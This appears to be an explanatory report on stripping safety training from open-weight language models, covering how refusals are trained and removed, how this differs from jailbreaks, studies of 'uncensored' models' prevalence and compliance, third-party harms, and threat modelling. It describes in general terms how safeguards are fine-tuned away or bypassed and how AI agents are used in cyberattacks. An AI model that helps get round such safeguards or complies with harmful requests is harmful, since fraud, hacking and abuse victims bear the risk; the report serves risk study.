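# Removing safety training from language models: risks to others, ethical limits and checks before release

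## What safety training does and what it means to remove it

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a huge amount of text and uses them to answer questions, write and carry out tasks. The companies that build these models also train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. This is called safety training. Some companies publish their models as files that anyone can download, and anyone who does can train the model further until it no longer refuses. The result is a safety-stripped model, which the people who make it often call "uncensored".

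A person may want a model without safety training for ordinary reasons, such as writing crime fiction or studying computer viruses. But a model that helps anyone with anything will also help a fraudster, whose victims are third parties, meaning people who did not make, change or use the model. The best downloadable models are only several months behind the leading closed models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries.

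### How a model learns to refuse

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its neural network act on one another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released for download in August 2025, has about 117 billion weights, which fit on a single high-end graphics chip, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run privately and change. Many people call these models "open source", although most of their developers do not release the training code or data.

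The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of chemistry, law and programming but mostly continues whatever text it receives. The developer has not yet trained it to refuse particular questions.

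The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change how it behaves. The developer may show the model examples of good answers, or ask people to rate its answers and then reward the kind they prefer. Most of this training makes the model a useful assistant. Safety training is the part that teaches it to refuse, or handle carefully, requests that the developer judges harmful. After safety training, a model might explain what a nerve agent does to the body but decline to explain how to make one.

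A model that has learned to refuse a chemistry question still has the chemical knowledge in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. The wrapper makes the change look deeper than it is, and a modest amount of relevant training revives the hidden ability.

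In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI saw the same pattern when they trained the company's own model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. The retrained model refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It also did far better on a biology test where the public version had scored zero because it declined to answer. Part of that gain came from extra training in biology, so it overstates how much knowledge the refusals had hidden.

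All this applies only to knowledge that is in the weights. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, an approach that O'Brien and colleagues studied. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Partial filtering seems to achieve less. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, and Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same cut.

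Deleting knowledge from a finished model has proved difficult. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) looks for a method that a developer could apply after training, that would resist attempts to recover the lost ability, and would leave other skills intact. In experiments with harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, none of the methods met all three requirements.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

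Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Both can have safeguards, meaning anything that limits misuse. Safety training and data filtering shape the model's weights. A company that hosts a model can also use filters to block harmful requests and answers, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and ban the people responsible. For example, Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for hacking and biological weapons risks and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

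These layers back one another up. If a cleverly worded request gets past the model's training, a filter may still catch the output. But someone who downloads the model gets only the weights, without the filters.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of pretraining data | In the weights | Remains, and resists later training better than refusals do |
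| Safety training | In the weights | Remains until someone trains it away |
| Filters on requests and answers | Around the model | Absent, unless whoever runs the copy installs new ones |
| Monitoring of use | Around the model | Absent; the developer cannot see what people do with private copies |
| Account bans | Around the model | Useless; a private copy needs no account |

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned that businesses might need to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products. It called the accompanying document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build and maintain the systems. Some developers also offer guard models, which screen prompts and check responses. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats these as a starting point for businesses that want to build their own protections.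 But a person with bad intentions can leave them out.

Researchers have also stripped safeguards from closed models, using online services through which some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Peter Henderson, one of those researchers, argued in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) that a closed model with such a service has a risk profile closer to that of an open one. But the host still holds the weights, so it can inspect what customers submit and switch off a version that turns out badly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that it cannot be reversed.

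### Why nobody can recall a release

Bengio and colleagues write that once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw every copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which makes it significantly harder for casual wrongdoers to get, but a determined one needs only a single copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

A company that discovers a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but the old one still works, and people who prefer it will keep using it. OpenAI acknowledged that if attackers retrained gpt-oss to cause harm, the company could not add further mitigations or revoke access.

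That permanence also accounts for much of what people value in open weights. A laboratory can build on a model without fear that its maker will withdraw it, a clinic can keep patients' records on its own machines, and speakers of a minority language can adapt a model that no company would adapt for them. Bengio and colleagues count privacy and such adaptation among the main benefits of open release. The developer can weigh these benefits against the dangers only before publication, and has to consider what other people could turn the model into. Some developers therefore now run malicious fine-tuning tests, in which they retrain their own model as an attacker would.

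A model with its safety training removed is no easier to recall than any other model released for download. If its maker uploads it and regrets the decision a week later, the people who have already downloaded it still have their copies.

### What counts as removal

Removing safety training, strictly defined, means deliberately changing a model's weights so that it complies with requests its developer trained it to refuse as harmful. Because the change is in the weights, it lasts and is included in every copy of the file. The change is deliberate if the person making it intends to remove the refusals, whether or not they intend harm, so the definition covers both a researcher and a fraudster.

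Removing safety training takes little effort and has become easier. Bengio and colleagues call the safeguards of open-weight models "much easier to remove" than those of closed ones. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that the work, which once took time and deep expertise, had become dramatically more accessible within months. The University of Waterloo reported in *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale for harm'* (2026) that researchers there and at the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and found that they could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one.

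Public discussion often confuses removing safety training with other ways of getting a model to answer dangerous questions. The most common of these is the jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals, for example by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. A jailbreak does not change the model's weights, so the next user meets the same refusals. If the safety training has been removed, users can ask harmful questions directly, without a jailbreak. Developers collect successful jailbreaks and train their models against them while attackers look for new ones, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a game of cat and mouse. One project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

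Fine-tuning a model on harmless data for an unrelated purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident. The result may be just as dangerous as deliberate removal, but nobody intended it and quite possibly nobody has noticed. A base model is a different case because it never had safety training to remove.

Helpful-only models are versions without refusals that a developer keeps in-house for testing. Wallace and colleagues used one, a variant of OpenAI's o3, to estimate what an attacker could get out of a closed model. In conversation, a helpful-only model may be indistinguishable from a safety-stripped one. They differ in who can use them, and that difference would disappear if somebody stole the helpful-only model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

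Fine-tuning that adds dangerous skill is different from removing safety training, although one person can do both. Wallace and colleagues treat them as distinct kinds of malicious training. Removing refusals gives access to what the model can already do, whereas training in a dangerous field is meant to extend what it can do. Adding skill also demands more of the person doing it, and a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the biology data that OpenAI used. A report that someone has "uncensored" a model is therefore no evidence that the model has become more capable, and a model can gain dangerous skill while its refusals stay in place.

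### Hard cases

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. R1 avoided or deflected questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained it and published the result as R1-1776. Its specialists identified about 300 censored topics, according to Sherwood News' *Perplexity claims to have purged Chinese censorship and propaganda*, and the new version would answer questions such as "Who is Xi Jinping?" Perplexity reports in its *R1 1776* model card that the model's mathematics and reasoning remained on a par with the original's. *R1dacted* (2025) describes an independent test on 10,030 prompts that had triggered censorship in R1. R1-1776 showed none of the original's censorship patterns on any of them.

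Perplexity deliberately changed the weights to get rid of refusals that DeepSeek had trained in, so in form this looks exactly like removing safety training. Wallace and colleagues cite Perplexity among the makers of "uncensored" models when they discuss training against refusals. DeepSeek may have added those refusals because it judged the questions harmful, or it may have been satisfying censors. Either way, a refusal to describe China's form of government protects no third party from injury, and it would be misleading to treat its loss as the same kind of change as the loss of a refusal to help with a nerve agent.

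It is more informative to specify which refusals are gone. R1-1776 has lost its political refusals, but Perplexity's model card contains nothing about requests that could harm others, and a test on censored political topics can't show whether the model still refuses those requests. We shouldn't assume it does, because fine-tuning for one purpose can weaken other kinds of refusals. The published evidence supports calling R1-1776 uncensored in the ordinary sense, but not safety-stripped.

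Suppose a clinic has a model that refuses to say which common painkillers are unsafe to take together. The model learned to refuse because the question is worded like questions about poisoning, though the developer never meant to forbid it. Retraining the model to answer would correct a mistake in the safety training without removing anything the developer wanted, as long as the model still refuses to help someone poison a relative. The clinic would have to test that it does.

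A bank's security analysts want a model that will take apart malicious software and explain how it works. The model they downloaded refuses, so they retrain it. In this case the developer intended the refusal, because the same explanation could help a criminal improve the software. The analysts have therefore removed safety training, though over a narrow range and for a good purpose. They may also have made the model more dangerous without intending to, since Wallace and colleagues warn that training in ordinary cybersecurity skills can also raise harmful capability. The bank can decide who uses the model while it stays on the bank's own servers, but loses that control if it publishes the weights.

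## How removing safety training puts other people at risk

Someone who strips a model of its refusals and uses it only to write horror stories puts nobody else in danger. The argument against removing safety training is about third parties, and it has five premises:

1. The model can give real help with some kinds of harm.
2. Its refusals were keeping some people from getting that help.
3. Removing the refusals puts the help in more hands, above all when the person who removed them shares the result.
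4. The victims are outsiders, who gain nothing from the model and never agreed to the risk.
5. Nobody can monitor the copies or withdraw them.

If all five hold, removing a model's refusals raises the risk to other people. Whether the person who removed them is also to blame for what others do with the model is a separate moral question. The argument is weaker for some models. A small model that writes poor code is little use to a hacker even if it never refuses, and a model without refusals that stays on one laboratory's server reaches few people.

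Discussions of the evidence often conflate whether safety-stripped models exist, whether they comply with harmful requests, and whether anybody has used one to hurt another person. Researchers have counted the models and tested how often they comply, but it is much harder to show that a particular victim suffered because of one.

### What help a model can give

Fraud and harassment depend largely on writing. A romance scammer has to keep up affectionate conversations with several victims for weeks, perhaps in a language he speaks badly, and a language model can write most of the messages for him.

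Hacking demands more skill, and open-weight models have become good at it. Lawfare described an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released within about two months of the leading closed models of the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The evaluators found Kimi competitive with them on structured cybersecurity tasks, though weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the think tank RAND, says that Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, can generate and run scripts on demand and is quickly becoming easier to install. The RAND researchers also saw one AI model build on the progress a different model had made against a target. However, Claude Code runs on a hosted model, so this work shows what an AI agent can do for a novice but not that the novice needs a model with its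 safety training removed.

The evidence on biological weapons comes from tests of knowledge. For example, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss not to refuse requests, then tested it on biology questions. Producing a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which a downloaded model does not provide.

Many people object that the information is public anyway. The developer of a program for removing refusals told NPR, the American public radio network, that an AI model processes and retrieves information, much like a search engine. He regards criminal use as a consequence of models being tools. His remarks appear in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story republished by Michigan Public.

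Comparing a language model to a search engine makes sense for single facts, since refusing to name a poison that any encyclopaedia lists protects hardly anyone. The comparison works less well for tasks that take many steps. Someone who gets stuck following instructions from a website has to ask another person, who may refuse or call the police. A model without safety training can identify the mistake and suggest a correction, and it can write a program for the particular computer that the user wants to attack.

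A model stripped of its safety training may also encourage a user's violent plans. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US terrorism research consortium, told NPR that some of these models respond enthusiastically to talk of building a bomb. He worried about the effect on an isolated person. A library book on explosives doesn't carry this risk. Hunter was describing a demonstration, though, and gave no example of a model persuading someone to commit violence.

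### Whether refusals stop anyone

Refusals are easy to get around, so critics have a reason to think that removing them changes little. Models with their safety training intact still answer roughly a fifth of the harmful requests that researchers give them. Criminals can also buy a way past a closed model's refusals. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a subscription chatbot whose owners advertised it to criminals in 2026 as having no filters. Researchers at ThreatDown, a security company, found that the owners were reselling jailbroken access to Grok, xAI's hosted model, and that nobody had removed its safety training.

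The same case suggests that refusals do hinder criminals. If anyone could talk a hosted model into helping with a crime, criminals would have little reason to pay for a subscription to one that always agrees. NPR reported a smaller example from a cybercrime forum, where one user asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls and another recommended a program that removes guardrails. The first user already wanted to commit fraud but didn't know how to get past the model's refusals.

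Attackers also consider refusals when they choose a model. In November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about Artex, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and lets it carry out much of an attack by itself. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reported that Artex works with many models, including Claude and GPT. In the installations that investigators examined, attackers mostly ran it on models from DeepSeek. The FBI said this was because these models are capable and cheap, and showed no noticeable guardrails when attackers presented the work as security testing. The FBI did not rank these reasons, so price may have mattered more than guardrails.

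People who give up a harmful plan after a model refuses to help are hard to count, because they commit no crime and appear in no police file. The case that refusals deter people therefore rests on how criminals behave when they meet refusals, and on the reasonable expectation that an obstacle works best against people with little skill or only a passing intention.

### How many safety-stripped models there are

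According to the NPR story, which has the most recent count, the hosting site Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models in May 2026 whose makers had used one particular removal technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The total for all techniques would be higher. The models are on ordinary public websites, as WYSU pointed out, although a member of Congress who had watched a demonstration spoke of a kind of black market.

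Two earlier studies covered every technique. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" in model names, tags and descriptions. After he filtered out other kinds of software, 8,608 entries from 1,303 accounts remained, with about 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. Download figures were unavailable for roughly a tenth of the entries. Hugging Face then had more than two million models, so these entries made up well under one per cent of them.

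Hugging Face's download figure counts downloads, not people, so someone who runs a model on a newly rented machine each day is counted every time. For comparison, one popular ordinary model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, had 38.4 million downloads by itself. Sokhansanj's search terms also included "roleplay", which will have brought in some models that their makers built for storytelling without meaning to remove safety training.

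Using a different method, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, estimated a larger number of uncensored models, 11,598. Because many makers don't say that they have removed a model's refusals, the researchers traced 17,104 candidates back to the models and datasets they were built from. They then trained software to predict from these origins whether a model was likely to be uncensored. The software was right about 99 per cent of the time on models whose status the researchers already knew.

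Their definition of "uncensored" is much wider than "safety-stripped" because it covers any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is a base model from the French company Mistral. The list also includes Perplexity's politically uncensored R1-1776. About three quarters of the entries are compressed copies of other uncensored models, made to run on smaller computers. The number of times someone removed a model's safety training must be far lower than 11,598. The NPR count probably includes many compressed copies too.

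None of these figures is a reliable count of safety-stripped models, but together they show that thousands of versions are available to anyone who looks. Sokhansanj found that growth slowed in summer 2025 and linked this to a shortage of notable new models to modify. The NPR figures, which cover only one technique, suggest a large rise between 2024 and May 2026.

### How often the models comply

Both studies also put harmful requests to a sample of models.

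| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 20 modified, 5 unmodified | 84 uncensored, 22 with safeguards |
| Harmful requests | 50 | 55 |
| What counted as compliance | GPT-5 judged that the model had complied partly or fully | The answer contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases |
| Compliance of modified or uncensored models | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| Compliance of ordinary models | 19.2% | 23.1% |

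The results agree closely, given that the researchers chose and scored the models so differently. In both studies the ordinary models were far from perfect at refusing harmful requests, and the uncensored ones still refused some. Sokhansanj found wide variation within each group. One unmodified model complied with 39 per cent of the requests, while the most compliant modified model answered nearly all of them. Size made no consistent difference, so a model small enough for a home computer could be as compliant as one several times larger.

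The averages combine results that differ by kind of harm. Sokhansanj drew some of his requests from Chinese rules on social stability and the labelling of synthetic media, and ordinary models often complied with those. On requests for harmful instructions, which included writing phishing messages (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords), ordinary models almost never complied, while modified ones did so more than three quarters of the time. Lin and colleagues found that uncensored models answered 89 per cent of requests about malicious software and 79 per cent of those about fraud, compared with 30 and 25 per cent for ordinary models. Refusals therefore fall sharply in areas where the victim is someone other than the user.

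The comparison group of five unmodified models was small, and it did not consist simply of the originals of the twenty modified models. Lin and colleagues partly addressed this by testing some modified models alongside their originals. Compliance rose from 13–21 per cent in the originals to 68–78 per cent in the modified versions, depending on how the makers had removed the refusals. These results make it hard to argue that the modified models came from unusually permissive originals.

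A model can comply with a harmful request without giving useful help, for example by writing malicious software that doesn't run. GPT-5 agreed with Sokhansanj on whether the model had complied in 299 of 300 sampled answers, which supports the scoring of compliance but doesn't show that the answers would work. Lin and colleagues had two other models rate how harmful the answers were, and uncensored models averaged above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those ratings were based on how the answers read, so a convincing but wrong answer could still have scored high.

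### Who gets the help

A capable criminal group can remove a model's refusals itself, so sharing stripped models makes little difference to it. This is probably the best objection to the claim that removal makes harmful help available to more people. Skilled hackers can also work without AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and attributed their low cost largely to hacking programs like Artex combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to hosted ones. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also said none of the weaknesses under attack were new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

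The agency also said the tools gave attackers "an uplift in capability". This seems to mean that attackers could already perform each step, but AI lets them perform more of the steps, faster and against more targets. That increases the risk to small businesses that criminals used to ignore. The FBI went further and said that Artex allows people with minimal technical expertise to run complex operations against several targets at once. Neither agency said that the models involved had been stripped of their safety training, so their accounts are evidence about the risks of easily available AI help in general, and only indirect evidence about the risks of removing safety training.

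Sharing altered models matters most for people who could not remove the refusals themselves or would not take the trouble. Sokhansanj found that five accounts supplied about 61 per cent of all recorded downloads, and twenty accounts supplied 86 per cent. Some of these accounts mainly repackage models that others have altered. More than half of the entries contained files in a format meant for consumer hardware, and models of the most common size fit on a mid-range graphics card. A few dozen enthusiasts have in effect done the technical work for everyone else, so people who download their models do not need to know how to remove refusals.

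Criminals do use uncensored models, though Lin and colleagues found only small numbers. Of the 16,106 listings they collected from three underground forums, 32 concerned uncensored models. Twenty of these advertised applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to commercial criminal chatbots. Some advertisers claimed their applications ran on GPT-J, an old base model that never had safety training, so not every model described as uncensored has had its safety training removed.

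The researchers also found 52 public websites that offered uncensored models. Ten provided help with hacking or malicious code. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play, which Lin and colleagues classed as malicious, although an adult's erotic conversation with a chatbot about invented adults has no third-party victim. Of 229 freely available programs that used uncensored models, most had harmless purposes, such as processing documents, and the researchers judged 14 malicious. Most of this activity seems to be private entertainment and tinkering, with a smaller criminal market that uses the same models.

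A reader could accept all this and still doubt that one more model with its safety training removed matters when thousands are already available. The marginal risk depends on how much more capable the new model is than the existing ones.

### Who bears the risk

Someone who downloads a model with its safety training removed chooses to use it, benefits from it and can delete it. But a pensioner who loses her savings to a scam written with the model's help had no say in that choice, and may never learn that AI was involved.

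Models without safety training can also benefit people who don't use them. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help people catch criminals and study cyberattacks. Hunter mentioned police forces that might use them to simulate terrorist plots. A bank's customers are safer if its analysts use such a model to understand malicious software. But much of this benefit would remain if only vetted defenders had the models, while public release also gives them to the people they are defending against. Vetting may, however, exclude independent researchers who don't have a well-known employer.

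Other technologies also put people at risk without their consent. Pedestrians never agreed to the risk from other people's cars, but most societies accept it because cars are useful, drivers can be traced through number plates, and injured people can claim on insurance. Someone harmed through the use of a model without safety training usually cannot identify who is responsible and has no fund to claim from. The risk may still be acceptable, but a benefit to users does not cancel a harm to strangers, because different people receive them.

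Wide access matters more when a single misuse could do great harm. Fraud and harassment usually hurt one person or household at a time, and the total grows with the number of people willing to do them. An attack with a biological weapon could kill thousands. Very few people would attempt one, but if a model has millions of users, one who is both willing and able is enough. Easier access might therefore be dangerous even if nearly every user is harmless, provided that the model lets someone make a weapon they could not have made without it.

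### What a company can see and a private copy hides

A company that hosts a model can notice a threat and report it. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026), OpenAI flagged conversations in which a man threatened to kill his former girlfriend, and a referral to the FBI led to his arrest. The monitoring benefited a third party who probably knew nothing about it. If the man had typed the same words into a model on his own computer, no company would have seen them.

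Hosted models also leave records that police can ask for. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes a man whom investigators accuse of making more than 200 nonconsensual sexual videos of a woman he knew. The FBI obtained details of his prompts with a search warrant.

That case also shows the limits of monitoring, since he had allegedly made all those videos before the police stepped in. Criminals can also hide behind other people's accounts. Greig reported that Amazon had found groups using Artex to steal the digital keys that give access to hosted models, then using those keys to pay for further thefts. Private copies can still be investigated, because police who seize a computer may find the model and saved conversations on it. But the police need a suspect first, and a host's monitoring can sometimes identify one before anyone gets hurt.

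Withdrawal failed to contain Artex, which is a program rather than a model but spread in the same way. Its developer published it in August 2026 and took it down in October after criminals had used it. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still distributing it in late November. The FBI knew of modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 installations visible on the public internet.

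### Documented harms

The studies, news reports and official alerts discussed here include no confirmed victims of a language model whose safety training had been removed. Several cases come close, and the ways they differ from a confirmed case are instructive.

In the Artex attacks, criminals took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI alert published in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The alert also describes an attack through a backup service that led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of the service's customers. It gives no evidence that anyone had removed a model's safety training. The attackers could choose models that already refused few requests, so they may not have needed to remove it.

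Sexual abuse material provides the clearest examples of harm to third parties, but most known cases involve models other than language models. OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026) describes a group that modified a generative model to get past its safety controls and sold obscene images and videos that it produced. The group made hundreds of thousands of images, and a court in Zhejiang convicted them. However, the model generated pictures rather than text, and the OECD's summary doesn't identify any real person in them.

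In other cases the safeguards were still in place or the tool is unknown. An American photographer faces more than 200 charges over child sexual abuse material that he allegedly made with Grok, according to the OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026), and several families are suing. Grok is a hosted model, so removing its safety training was unnecessary. An Ohio man pleaded guilty after prosecutors accused him of using AI to forge intimate images, some of children, for a harassment campaign. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1448* does not identify his tools as models with their safety training removed.

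Stalkers can also use language models. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* describes the arrest of a Massachusetts man accused of harassing a female professor for seven years. He is also accused of building a chatbot that posed as her, gave strangers her real address and invited them to come over. This is the kind of everyday harm we would expect if the third-party argument is right. Nobody has reported which model the chatbot ran on, or whether an unaltered version would have refused.

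Lin and colleagues came closer to linking uncensored language models with abuse. They traced an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users to two uncensored open-weight models that its operators had renamed. The service had reportedly hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. Its rules forbade such prompts and it had begun to remove them, but some users looked for ways around the ban. The study documents harmful use of uncensored models but does not identify a victim.

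The evidence on terrorism is only anecdotal. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit organisation, told NPR about a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Nobody has confirmed the claim, and NPR did not report an attack. None of these sources describes a mass-casualty attack that involved a model with its safety training removed.

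Crimes committed with stripped models, those whose safety training has been removed, could go unrecorded, so a count of zero such crimes is limited evidence of safety. A fraud victim sees only the message and can't tell whether a stripped model, an ordinary one or a person wrote it. Police have little reason to identify the model if they can prove the fraud without it. The count may also be zero because stripped models add little to crime, since criminals can get enough help from hosted services and permissive models. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to recover the model and its conversations from suspects' computers and check whether the original version would have refused.

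## How to draw a threat model for a model anyone can modify

Before deciding whether to publish a model's weights, a developer has to work out who might misuse the model and how much harm they could do. A threat model is a written account of the likely attackers, their money and skill, the steps they would take and the people they would hurt. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US government's standards institute, calls this a threat profile and advises developers to write a list of these profiles before they start training.

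Without a threat model, two people can argue about whether a model is dangerous while thinking of different attackers. A model may greatly help a teenager even if a professional hacker would learn nothing from it.

### The parts of a threat model

Suppose a developer is worried about ransom attacks, in which criminals lock a business's files and demand payment to unlock them. The threat model starts with the actor, who could be a teenager working alone, a criminal gang or a government's hackers. It then describes the actor's aim, since people with similar skills may want different things. A gang that wants money will usually give up on a well-defended business and try another, but a government that wants to sabotage a particular power station will keep trying.

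Money and skill affect what the actor can do without help and what they can do to the model. NIST suggests assessing an attacker's expertise, time and suppliers, and their ability to fine-tune a model or get around its safeguards. Access means how the actor can reach the model. Someone with the weights can train away the refusals that someone with only a chat window has to deal with.

The developer then lists the steps that lead to the harm. In a ransomware attack, the criminals have to find a business with weak security, get into its network, lock the files and collect the money without getting caught. A model may help with only some of these steps, so the developer needs to find the one where the criminals would fail without it.

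In an invented example, a novice might have a 90 per cent chance of completing each of three steps but only a 1 per cent chance of completing the fourth, getting into the network. The chance of completing all four is about 0.7 per cent. A model that made the three easy steps certain would raise the overall chance only to 1 per cent. If the model instead raised the chance of getting in to 50 per cent, the overall chance would rise to about 36 per cent.

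Next, the developer lists the safeguards they assume will hold. For a hosted model, these can include refusals, filters and account bans, if the developer has tested them. For an open-weight model, the developer has to assume that all of these are gone, since the attacker may be using a private copy without refusals. Wallace and colleagues criticised earlier open-weight releases because the developers had estimated possible harm from how often the published version refused unsafe prompts, although a determined attacker would not use that version.

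In the threat model, the developer can still count gaps in the model's knowledge as protection, such as dangerous chemistry filtered out of the training data, except any that the attacker could fill. It can also count safeguards outside the model, such as the customer screening done by some companies that make DNA to order, and the email filters and intrusion detection software that businesses use. The developer does not control these outside safeguards, so it should check that they would work against the attacker it has in mind.

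The last part of the threat model covers the people harmed. A ransom attack on a clinic costs the owners money, and patients may miss treatment or have their medical records published. NIST recommends counting indirect losses, such as lost business and the cost of extra defences. It also warns that some harms, including loss of privacy, are hard to express in money.

### Estimating the added harm

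A developer can combine these parts into an estimate of the harm that a release would add:

> Expected added harm = the sum, over all groups of actors, of: number of people × chance that each one tries × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × size of the harm

The subtraction removes harm that would have happened anyway. The result depends on which other tools attackers would have, and people disagree about which tools to assume.

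Here is an example for ransom attacks on small businesses over one year. All the numbers are invented.

| | Novices | Experienced criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 50,000 | 500 |
| Chance that each one tries | 2% | 80% |
| Attempts | 1,000 | 400 |
| Chance of success without the model | 1% | 40% |
| Chance of success with the model | 4% | 42% |
| Extra successful attacks | 30 | 8 |
| Loss from each attack | $20,000 | $200,000 |
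| Added harm | $600,000 | $1,600,000 |

The total is $2.2 million. The experienced criminals carry out 168 successful attacks with the model's help, but they would have carried out 160 without it, so the release accounts for only eight of them.

Now suppose that novices succeed 10 per cent of the time with the model instead of 4 per cent, with everything else unchanged. They carry out 90 extra attacks instead of 30, which adds $1.8 million of harm, and the total rises to $3.4 million. Novices' share of the added harm rises from about a quarter to more than half. A developer might not be able to tell which case it is in, because in a trial with 50 novices it should expect about two successes in the first case and five in the second, a difference that could easily be luck.

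NIST describes three ways a model can add harm: automation lets each attacker make more attempts, attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and accessibility brings in people who could not have tried before. The formula covers only attainment, because it takes the number of attempts as fixed.

NIST gives the example of a model that automates a task that takes up 20 per cent of an attacker's working time. Each attack then takes four fifths as long, so the attacker can make 25 per cent more attempts. If nothing else changes, harm also rises by 25 per cent. NIST adds that the real increase usually differs from this estimate. It may be smaller if the extra targets are harder to break into than the usual ones, or larger if quicker attacks attract more criminals.

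The calculation also has to account for accessibility, because a model can lead more people to attempt an attack. Suppose that the model in the table also makes hacking look easy, so that 4 per cent of novices try instead of 2 per cent. There are now 2,000 attempts, and 80 of them succeed. Without the model there would have been ten successes, so the model is responsible for 70 extra successful attacks and $1.4 million of harm. That total includes every success by the newcomers, since they would not have tried without the model.

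Most of the newcomers whom AI draws into attempting attacks may still fail. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the added harm from a model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it gives these extra attempts their own success rate. In the two most advanced of its five tiers of attack, the newcomers are less skilled than established attackers and succeed less often. The average success rate can therefore fall while harm rises.

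In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied a similar formula to nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with it. In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated harm. No single factor explained the increase, so a developer that measures only whether attacks succeed more often could miss much of the danger.

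### Three published threat models

Published threat models describe different attackers, and this affects what a developer has to test. For the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues imagined a well-funded expert who retrains a single model. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a covert attacker who uses two models together. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) is about what many small groups might do as fine-tuning gets cheaper.

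| | The well-funded expert | The covert attacker | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and skill | Expertise in training models and a seven-figure budget in dollars for computing | Enough skill to combine the work of two models | Limited, so cost matters |
| Access | The weights of a strong model | A weak model without refusals and a strong model with safeguards | Downloadable models that they can fine-tune |
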